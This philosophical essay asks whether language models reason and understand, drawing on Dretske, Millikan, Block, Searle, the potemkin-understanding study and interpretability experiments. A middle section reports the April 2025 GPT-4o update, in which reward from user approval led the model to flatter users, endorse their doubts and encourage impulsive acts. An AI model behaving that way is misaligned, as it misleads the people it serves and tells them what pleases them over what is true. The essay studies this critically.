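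Changing the text is a more direct test, just as changing the Sokoban network's memory was a better test than reading it. Suppose a model adds up a long column of numbers and writes a running total after each one. An experimenter changes one running total from 214 to 224 and lets the model continue. If the final sum is ten too high, the model was using the written totals. If the sum is still correct, the model may have been keeping its own count all along, or it may have read the altered figure, detected the error and corrected it. The second explanation is probably right if the model's text mentions a mistake, but if the model reaches the right sum without mentioning one, it didn't need the steps it wrote out.

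### Whether imitating reasoning is reasoning

Kempt and Lavie think that models like R1-Zero reason, even though the models don't understand what they are reasoning about. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models put together probable sequences of words without any grasp of meaning. Kempt and Lavie accept that this was a fair description of earlier models. But a model that writes out its steps can find an error in them and reach a conclusion it didn't have before, so the comparison with a parrot doesn't fit it.

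Their main argument is that reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and that a system can gain this ability by imitating people who think aloud. People often learn this way. A child copies the method for long division well before she sees why it works, and many adults never see why. We still say they worked out the answer.

The word "simulated" doesn't weaken this argument, because a good enough imitation of some activities is an instance of the real thing. A child playing shopkeeper really does add up the prices if she gets the total right, even though she owns no shop.

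Kempt and Lavie's definition is more of a problem, because it says that reasoning can be purely a matter of behavior. Thorndike's cats clawed at everything until the door opened, which solved their problem and gave them new information about the loop. If that isn't reasoning, something about the process has to matter as well as the result. Kempt and Lavie supply part of what is missing when they stress that the model uses its own earlier steps, but their argument is only as strong as the evidence that the answer depends on those steps.

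Kempt and Lavie discuss two objections from other researchers. Felin and Holweg argue that people reason from beliefs about causes, which let them expect things their data don't support and reject things as impossible. They say a language model has only patterns in text and no experience of the world, so it can't strictly deduce anything. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that creating a system with human-level cognition by computational means would take an impossible amount of computing, even under ideal conditions. Kempt and Lavie reply that models which correct themselves seem capable of more than these arguments suggest. They add that it is unfair to compare a model with Newton when most people don't reason like Newton either.

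Felin and Holweg's objection is somewhat persuasive for reasoning about the physical world, since a person who has carried a full bucket knows things about water that she has never read. It is much less persuasive in mathematics, because subtracting 905 candy hearts from 2,024 requires no experience of candy hearts. Learning from data also doesn't rule out causal beliefs in general, since Dasgupta's programs learned from reward to tell causes from correlations. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues concerns the whole of human cognition, and a system could reason about algebra while falling far short of that.

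Kempt and Lavie also consider the more ambitious interpretation that the written steps put into words symbol processing inside the network. They see little reason to believe this yet, though they don't rule it out. They regard the models' reasoning as brittle, because it lacks common sense and a single wrong step can spoil everything that follows. This brittleness isn't a good basis for denying that models reason, because some of it will lessen as they get better at checking their work, and one wrong step easily spoils people's reasoning too.

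### Which arguments survive

R1-Zero's results are strong evidence that a language model can do more than repeat and shuffle what it has read. Practice on other problems raised the share it solved of a set of hard competition problems from one in six to more than three in four, so it learned something general about solving them. When its answers depend on its written steps, it reasons in the second sense, because it works out consequences that nobody gave it.

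These results don't undermine the argument that the models owe their reasoning to people, and the comparisons with pretrained models, if anything, strengthen it. But the argument is about where the ability came from, and a woman who learned algebra from a textbook can still reason about algebra. It is better used against the claim that reward alone is enough to produce reasoning. The Sokoban network is much better evidence for that claim, even though it can do far less.

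High scores also don't show that a model meets the taking condition, since it could solve every problem on an examination even if its conclusions never resulted from taking the earlier steps to support them. R1-Zero's tendency to recheck its work is more relevant, because a person who abandons a conclusion after finding a fault in the argument is treating the argument as her reason for it. The solution about the town of 900 people shows how hard it is to judge from the text whether a model is doing the same. The pretrained model that wrote it rejected a negative number of residents, as a person would, but then accepted 73 based on two false sums.

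A mathematics score also can't show whether a model has the breadth Descartes demanded. This kind of reward needs a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones, and nobody has written one for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence. R1-Zero did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, and on a standard test it correctly followed detailed instructions about the form of its answers only 47 percent of the time. To produce R1, which scored 83 percent, DeepSeek returned to training the model to imitate examples, and also rewarded it for answers that a second network, trained on preference judgments, rated as helpful.

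## The bird that learned to avoid a butterfly: how reward might give inner states a meaning

A network could subtract 905 from 2,024 correctly even if nothing inside it were about candy hearts or anything else. For its reasoning to be about the world, its inner states need content, meaning they must represent something as being so. That content should also affect what the network does. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that reward learning can give inner states content that affects behavior.

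### How a sight comes to mean something

Monarch butterflies taste foul to birds because they feed mainly on milkweed. Carr (2019), in *Jay vomiting*, reports that one bad meal is enough to make a young bird avoid them. We naturally say that a jay with this experience avoids monarchs because it takes them to be nasty. But its muscles respond to nerve signals, and a signal of the same strength and timing would have the same effect whatever it was about. Similarly, a vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, whatever the coin is worth.

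Dretske answered by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets off an effect, while a structuring cause is the reason the trigger has that effect rather than another. In his example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer's mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and program are the structuring causes. Nerve signals may trigger everything the jay does, but meaning could still help explain why those signals have the effects they do.

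*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) sets out the steps, applied here to the jay. Before its bad meal, the jay has a visual state, C, that occurs when the monarch's pattern is in view. C indicates the pattern, which for Dretske means that, under normal conditions, the probability that the pattern is present when C occurs is 1. At first C doesn't stop the jay from eating, but after the jay eats a monarch and gets sick, C makes it turn away. C came to control avoidance because it indicates the pattern, so it now has the function of indicating the pattern. Dretske held that a state with such a function represents what it is supposed to indicate.

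The last step makes error possible, because a thing with a function can fail to perform it, as a diseased heart fails to pump. Smoke can't indicate fire where there is no fire, but the jay can represent a butterfly that isn't there if a trick of the light produces C.

### Thermostats, plants and toads

A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating. Dretske denied that thought governs the thermostat's behavior, because an engineer used knowledge of that correlation to connect the state to the heating. The jay's connection formed without anyone having to know anything about butterflies.

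In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) recounts an objection from Daniel Dennett, who asked why learning must make the connection when evolution or design could also make it. One reply is that plants would then count as thinking, including one of Dretske's examples, the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it doesn't explain what the plant lacks. A better reply is that a gilia would probably change color on schedule even if the change had never benefited it, whereas the jay avoids monarchs only because of what happened when it ate one.

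By this standard, thought doesn't govern a toad's inborn tendency to snap at flies. That seems acceptable as a claim about the toad's behavior, but it would be strange to conclude that the toad's visual states are about nothing. Ruth Millikan's theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) avoids that conclusion. It explains content by function, and function by the effects that led earlier things of the same kind to survive and be copied. Natural selection and learning can each provide such a history, so both inborn and learned states can have content.

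Theories of this kind differ on which content a state has. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes Karen Neander's view that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving things because its function is to respond to them. Millikan focused instead on what must be true for the toad's use of the state to succeed. Snapping helped toads only when they swallowed food, so on her account the state represents food.

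### Monarch, bad-tasting or this pattern

The viceroy butterfly looks like a monarch but doesn't taste bad, and Carr notes that experienced birds avoid it too. Whether a bird that does this is mistaken depends on what its state C means. The bird is wrong about the viceroy if C means "monarch" or "bad-tasting", but right if C means only "this pattern".

Dretske's definition of indication has the odd result that what C indicates depends on which butterflies live nearby. Suppose that 95 of every 100 butterflies with the pattern are monarchs and the rest are viceroys. The probability of a monarch when C occurs is then 0.95, so C strictly indicates the pattern but not monarchs or a bad taste. On an island with no viceroys, the same state in the same sort of bird would indicate all three. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) argues more generally that Dretske's attempt to get representation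 by combining correlation with function fails, though Godfrey-Smith thinks the failure points toward a better theory.

If the jay eats a viceroy and feels fine, the prediction error weakens its avoidance. If it eats a foul-tasting butterfly of another species with the same pattern, nothing corrects it, even though the butterfly wasn't a monarch. "Bad to eat" therefore fits the jay's learning better than "monarch" or "this pattern", and is close to the meaning the jay's state would have on Millikan's account. Neander could still say that the visual state represents only the pattern, and that the jay has a separate expectation about the taste.

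The jay's fast learning is another problem for Dretske. He needs C to gain control because it indicates bad food, but the jay learned from one occasion when C and sickness occurred together. If it had eaten a viceroy just before falling ill for some other reason, it would probably have learned the same lesson. One could reply that jays learn from one meal because such lessons have usually been right, but those earlier lessons were learned by the jay's ancestors. Dretske's argument works better for a learner that needs thousands of trials, since a coincidence would not sustain the connection over that many trials.

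### Whether past training explains present behavior

Ludwig's deepest objection is about timing. C acquires its function only by coming to control avoidance, so having that function can't explain why it came to do so. The explanation is the earlier fact that C indicated the butterfly. A defender can say that when we mention C's meaning, we are referring to that earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't just mention the fact itself.

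This objection seems right, so Dretske did not show that meaning itself causes anything. But he was still right that facts about butterflies, as well as facts about nerves, explain why the jay's brain is now arranged as it is. On his theory, the facts about butterflies also determine what the jay's brain state means.

Ludwig also asks us to imagine someone who has existed for five minutes. We would still explain what he did by his reasons, though he has no history of learning. In a similar case, called Swampman, a perfect copy of a living adult forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the copy would not at first be an agent, a thing that performs actions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that such a creature's states could acquire content once it began to learn from feedback, which makes the view easier to accept. But the copy could do long division in its first minute,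 and it is hard to explain how without mentioning what it thinks about the numbers.

Another objection is that a belief can lead to different actions, depending on what else a person believes and wants. A man who believes that someone has insulted him may do nothing, answer back or plan his revenge. If reward ties a state to a single movement, the result is more like a habit than a belief. Ludwig doubted that there was any coherent way for a process like reinforcement to give a state the more flexible role. The Sokoban network is a good reason to think there is, because training by reward made its numbers for a box's route lead to different steps depending on where the player and the other boxes are.

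### From birds to trained machines

In 1993, Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks five years earlier. The claim also seems mistaken, because engineers choose a network's learning rule but not the connections that result. In this respect the network is more like the jay than the thermostat.

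Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions for action are too easy to meet. AlexNet is a network that assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. During training, a program compares each answer with the correct label and adjusts the network's connections. A pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas comes to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

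Butlin therefore also requires that the learning take account of how a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and that it promote some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions. A network that learned Atari video games from their scores meets this requirement, because it can come to favor a move that earns nothing immediately but leads to a position where it can score. AlexNet can't learn this way, because its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Parts of both networks have functions, but on Butlin's account only the game-playing network, as a whole, has a goal.

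Having a goal in Butlin's sense requires less than goal-directed action does, because a habit produced by reward can serve such a goal even if the animal no longer wants the outcome. Whether a system has such a goal also depends entirely on its history. If engineers trained a second network to copy the game player's moves, that network would have no goal, however well it played. This is hard to accept as a claim about what the copy will do next, but more reasonable as a claim about what would count as success for it, because training corrected the copy for failing to match the first network and never for losing a game.

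A language model that has only been pretrained has no goal by this standard, because its predictions in training don't affect the text it sees next. In training by reward, however, each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the reward depends on the whole answer.

Researchers can read facts about places and dates from the numbers inside some language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a match between internal states and the world doesn't show that the model represents the world. Dretske's and Millikan's theories suggest also checking whether the states guide the model's outputs and whether training gave them that role because of the match. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that evolution relies on random mutations, while training adjusts connections to reduce errors. This difference shouldn't matter much, because on these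 theories a feature's function depends on why it persisted, not on how it first arose.

### When people supply the reward

A checking program can reward a correct sum, but it can't judge most of what people ask chatbots. Engineers therefore use human ratings. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score s, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

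1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If people prefer answer A to answer B in 73 percent of comparisons, A's score should be about 1 higher than B's. Training then makes the language model more likely to write answers with high scores. The score reflects which answer people preferred, but not whether they preferred it because it was true, clear or flattering.

Human ratings could still connect a model's states to the world better than pretraining does. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pretraining favors probable words and produces apt sentences only because they are often probable too. When people rate a model's answers as helpful, honest and harmless, the aptness of those answers becomes part of why the model behaves as it does. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a similar suggestion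 by Coelho Mollo and Millière, using the example of users who report whether a chatbot's answer was true.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects that people can alter both the training text and the ratings however they like, so nothing guarantees a connection to the world. That is true, but a guarantee is too much to require. A jay's learning has none either, since an experimenter could put something nauseating on every harmless butterfly in its cage. The objection does show that content depends on what the raters respond to.

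Suppose raters check the dates in a model's answers about history and reject the wrong ones. A state that correlates with the correct date can then gain control of the answer because of that correlation, as Dretske requires. But suppose users also ask about their own business plans, and the raters, who can't tell which plans are sound, approve of encouragement. A state that correlates with "this person hopes to hear yes" will then gain control, and the raters won't correct encouragement that is false. By the test that favored "bad to eat" for the jay, the model's evaluation of an answer represents something like "people will approve of this". Approval coincides with truth when the answer is about dates, but not when it is about business plans.

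### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a real case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

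OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose someone asks about a bad plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the candid answer's total is 0.92 and the flattering one's is 0.63. With equal weights, the totals are 0.60 and 0.75, so training now favors flattery even though each signal's scores are the same as before.

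The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change might have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its tests before the release also relied on approval. The few users who tried the new model liked it, and the other measurements generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

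The case counts against Dretske's denial that an artificial system can learn in the way that matters. The engineers didn't intend to produce flattery, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it, so their intentions don't explain it in the way that an engineer's intentions explain what a thermostat does. What people approved of explains it better. But the case doesn't show which internal states produced the flattery. Researchers could look for them by showing a model the same flawed plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and finding internal numbers that change with its verdict. If altering those numbers made the model praise the stranger's plan too, they would be good candidates for a state that represents what will please the user.

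### To whom the reward matters

When GPT-4o received a low score, nobody got sick as the jay did. A critic can say that the score matters only to the engineers, who use it to shape a tool, so any meaning it produces is also theirs.

The part of this objection about where the reward comes from is weak. The jay didn't choose to find milkweed poison disgusting any more than the model chose its reward signals. In both cases, something else set the standard, and the learner's outputs and the feedback on them determined which connections formed. Butlin's account of goals also requires learning that factors in how outputs affect later inputs, but it doesn't require the learner to have chosen its reward.

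The critic has a stronger case about caring. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks separately what a system would need to have experiences that feel good or bad. His initial idea is that such experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. We can't tell from a reward signal alone whether a system has states like that, let alone whether it feels anything. But a state can have content without anyone caring about it, just as a driver who has stopped worrying about her car still knows what the oil light means.

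The jay and GPT-4o also differ in who can correct what they have learned. Dretske identified a basic desire with an animal's tendency to form connections when an act brings a certain result. The jay itself has that tendency, so if it eats a viceroy by mistake, it can begin to lose its fear of the pattern. In GPT-4o's case, the tendency belonged to the training process, which OpenAI ran separately. A user who objected to the flattery could change the rest of the conversation, but the model's connections stayed the same until OpenAI replaced the model.

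## Chatbots that define a concept and misapply it: what would show understanding

A chatbot's inner states might have content even if the chatbot doesn't understand the words it produces. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that don't rhyme, and when they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were showy fronts with nothing behind them.

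### Right definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose everyone who misunderstands haiku thinks either that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three-line poem counts. Both groups would accept a poem of five, eight and five syllables, so anyone who rejects it must understand the concept. But a model that misunderstood haiku in a way no person does could reject that poem and still misjudge many others.

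The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing new ones, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for producing and editing.

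The reported failure rate for classifying is twice the actual error rate. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5 percent of the examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical forum post, halves the other two rates as well, but this seems to be a mistake. The paper describes doubling only the rates for classifying, and its standard errors fit that description. With about 30 examples per model, a failure rate of 0.40 has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or about 0.09, which is typical of the standard errors in the paper. So the models did fail about two in five times when they had to produce an example.

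The post's better criticism is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Students often memorize a definition they can't apply, and without a human comparison we don't know how unusual the models' failures are. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The rhyme example is persuasive, but a language model receives text as tokens, not sounds, so it may have the concept of rhyme and still be bad at detecting rhymes. This limitation wouldn't explain the failures in game theory.

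In another test, which needed no comparison with humans, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the concept applied. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out their reasoning before answering, did so only about 2 percent of the time, so not all language models are as inconsistent as GPT-4o.

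In a third test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. They disagreed with their own answers about 31 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model could also approve its own wrong answers, which the test would miss. But in their example, a model correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejects the answer. Some of the 31 percent may therefore be slips rather than misunderstanding, since someone who draws a family tree correctly but miscounts when she checks it still knows what a cousin is.

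All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so we can't infer from these rates how often a chatbot of late 2026 would fail.

### Four meanings of "understands"

Someone who denies that a chatbot understands the word "rhyme" may mean that it doesn't use the concept consistently when it defines, recognizes and produces rhymes. She may mean that it has no inner model of the subject and only combines phrases that usually go together. She may mean that its words don't refer to anything in the world. Or she may mean that it isn't conscious of what it writes, as a person is when she notices a rhyme.

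The potemkin study directly tests only consistent use. Ned Block's well-known thought experiment bears on the inner model, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's on reference, and John Searle's on conscious grasp.

### Block's machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types its next line. The machine would talk as well as a person and pass any potemkin test, but all the intelligence in its answers would come from the people who wrote the conversations.

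Block's argument is about how a system works inside, so it applies whether programmers or a training process filled in the lookup table, and whether or not someone attached a camera to it. If he is right, good conversation alone cannot prove that a system has an inner model of what it is talking about.

However, no language model could be this machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, ten turns would produce 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, conversations. DeepSeek's R1-Zero has 671 billion adjustable numbers, so each number would have to store more than a billion billion conversations. A model could still rely on shallow regularities, such as which word usually follows the last few, because these take much less storage. To rule that out, researchers have to examine how the model computes its answers.

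### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk well enough. Then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

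Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning relates that form to something outside language.

The octopus story is less convincing as a prediction about behavior. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model has learned from text by a great many people, including some who have encountered bears. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that the advice comes from the people who wrote the text, and that the octopus still wouldn't recognize a bear if it saw one. That is a fair answer about reference, but it gives no reason to expect the system to be useless in an emergency.

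People can also refer to things they couldn't recognize. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers in his community could tell them apart. A chatbot's words might likewise get their reference from the people whose text it learned from. But Putnam meant to use the word as other people did, and he could have asked a forester to show him an elm. His example shows that a speaker can refer to elms without personal contact with them, but it doesn't show that a chatbot belongs to the community in the way he did.

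Most current chatbots have also learned from more than the form of text. Many take in images, and a model rewarded when its code passes tests has some connection to what the code does. Reward can also tie a model's states to facts, as the case of the raters who check dates suggested. The octopus argument therefore applies better to a model pretrained only on text than to a finished chatbot.

### Searle's Chinese room

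John Searle made a more radical argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back the characters the rules specify. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand Chinese merely by running a program, because the computer would have nothing that the man lacks.

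Searle's argument, like Block's, concerns how a system works inside. It applies to any program, however it was produced, so it wouldn't matter to Searle that reward had shaped the rules.

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But it doesn't follow that nothing in him understands it. If someone asks him in English whether he likes fish, he answers from his own tastes, but if the question is in Chinese, the rules might produce an answer that contradicts those tastes without his noticing. The Chinese answers would have to come from a different set of states, so what the man knows about himself is poor evidence about those states.

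The robot reply is that the program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see and handle things. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man wouldn't know where they came from. This is a good answer to the claim that the man would understand, but a much weaker one on whether the symbols refer to anything, since the symbol for "fish" would now depend on fish, whether or not the man knew it.

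Searle meant his conclusion to cover every kind of meaning, but his Chinese room story relies on what understanding is like for the man in the room. It is therefore most convincing about conscious understanding. If we are asking about an inner model, the man's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant, and we should examine the rulebook.

### What researchers have found inside networks

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and look for three kinds of it in neural networks. A network has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, what they call state-of-the-world understanding if it represents facts and keeps track of changes, and principled understanding if it has found a rule that unifies many facts.

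Their example of a concept comes from Templeton and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active when text in various languages mentioned the bridge or a picture showed it, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes as well as responding to the topic.

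Beckmann and Queloz's example for facts that change is Othello, a board game in which each move can flip several discs from one color to the other. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on written lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening that the researchers had left out of its training. Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes could read the state of every square from the network's activity if discs were labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When researchers altered the network's representation of the board, it made moves that were legal only on the altered board. As with the Sokoban network, this is good evidence of an inner model, though the Othello network learned by predicting text instead of by reward.

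An inner model doesn't determine what the network's words refer to. A mirror-image Othello board with its squares relabeled to match would fit the network's states equally well. "C5" names a particular square because of how people label boards, not because of anything in the network.

The clearest case of a rule is a network that learned to add numbers on a circle of 113, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first it memorized the sums in its training and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it got nearly all of the others right as well. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation. A turn of 55/113 of a circle is about 175.2 degrees, and 71/113 is about 226.2. Together they come to 401.4 degrees, which is a full circle and 41.4 degrees more, or 13/113 of a circle. The network combines the two angles with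 a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the total. The right answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores about 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. So the network repeats the sum on several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, and only 13 scores high on all of them.

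This network has found a general method, so it meets Beckmann and Queloz's highest standard. But it can't define addition or count apples, and a person whose only skill with numbers was this method would hardly qualify as understanding them. A system can therefore have a narrow inner model of a concept without being able to use the concept in the range of ways that the potemkin study tested.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that shallow methods persist alongside deeper ones. Near the end of a game, the Othello network seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then. A similar mix of methods could explain potemkin failures. A model might define a rhyme using one mechanism and choose a rhyming word using a largely separate one.

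### One concept put to several uses

One way to check is to change a model's representation of a concept and see which answers change. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several Claude models made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They looked for directions in a network's activity that make it more likely to produce particular words. For each word, they measured how a small change in the activity would affect the word's chance of appearing, immediately or later, and averaged the result over a thousand passages. Averaging picks out what the model could put into words in many situations, rather than only what it is about to write in one.

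In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the researchers found a representation of it in the model's middle layers. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such problems, similar swaps made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give the answer that fitted the new concept 70 percent of the time. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the "spider" representation was not simply a representation of the answer.

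They also replaced "France" with "China" while the model completed sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to fit China. One representation served several tasks, which is the kind of consistent use that potemkin failures lack. But such replacements worked in only 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the method may not find its representations of them.

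Another experiment showed that a model can use a language correctly while giving the wrong answer about which language it is using. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for the language of the passage, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Researchers could look for a similar split in a model that defines slant rhyme correctly but can't produce one.

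The method finds only concepts whose name is a single token, so it would miss many of those in the potemkin study. It also produces a list of concepts without showing how they fit together. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" could give the same list, although anyone who understands the sentences knows who bites whom in each.

### Whether any of this shows conscious grasp

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace. In one theory of the brain, this is a shared channel that makes a few pieces of information available for speech, memory and planning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who doesn't notice her brain adjusting her posture but can describe and think about an image that comes to mind.

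Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, argue that to be conscious of something is for it to enter the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) find many parallels between the model and the brain in their invited response, part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. But they urge caution because the model has no body or lasting memory of events, and largely lacks the self-sustaining activity of brains. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an openly available model.

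If Dehaene and Naccache's theory is right, the experiments are some evidence of conscious access in a machine. Searle would reject the theory, and the experiments can't show that he is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't establish whether Claude has experiences.

The model's descriptions of itself don't help much either. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model described its own "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language, but its descriptions of other people's feelings became flatter in the same way. The workspace evidently supports vivid writing about anyone's experience, and a novelist can write vividly about feelings she has never had.

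### Reasoning without understanding, and words without reasoning

People can reason with words they don't understand. Someone who is told that every dax is a wug and that no wug is a fep can conclude that no dax is a fep, even if the words don't refer to anything. But they must understand "every" and "no", and they must use "wug" in the same way both times, because the conclusion wouldn't follow if the word's meaning changed.

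So reasoning doesn't require every word to refer to something, but it does require some consistency in how words are used. This makes potemkin failures a problem for reasoning as well as for understanding. A model that changes its standard for a rhyme between steps can reach a false conclusion even if each step looks sound. Whether reasoning also requires conscious understanding depends on what we mean by reasoning. The network that adds numbers on a circle computes sums that weren't in its training data, and we can explain how without referring to consciousness.

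Block's machine would use every word correctly without reasoning, but nobody could build it. Gurnee and colleagues produced a more realistic case by suppressing the ten most active workspace directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each point in the text. The model could still write fluently, judge whether sentences were grammatical, tell positive reviews from negative ones and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But under the heaviest suppression, its score on problems with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider, fell to nearly zero.

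A system can therefore use words correctly in many familiar tasks without being able to take two steps of reasoning internally. But the same suppression badly damaged the model's analogies, summaries and translations. Brandom would say that the model had lost some of its understanding too, since he holds that understanding a claim includes knowing what follows from it. On school-level math problems, the model held up much better when it could write out its steps and read them back than when it had to answer at once.
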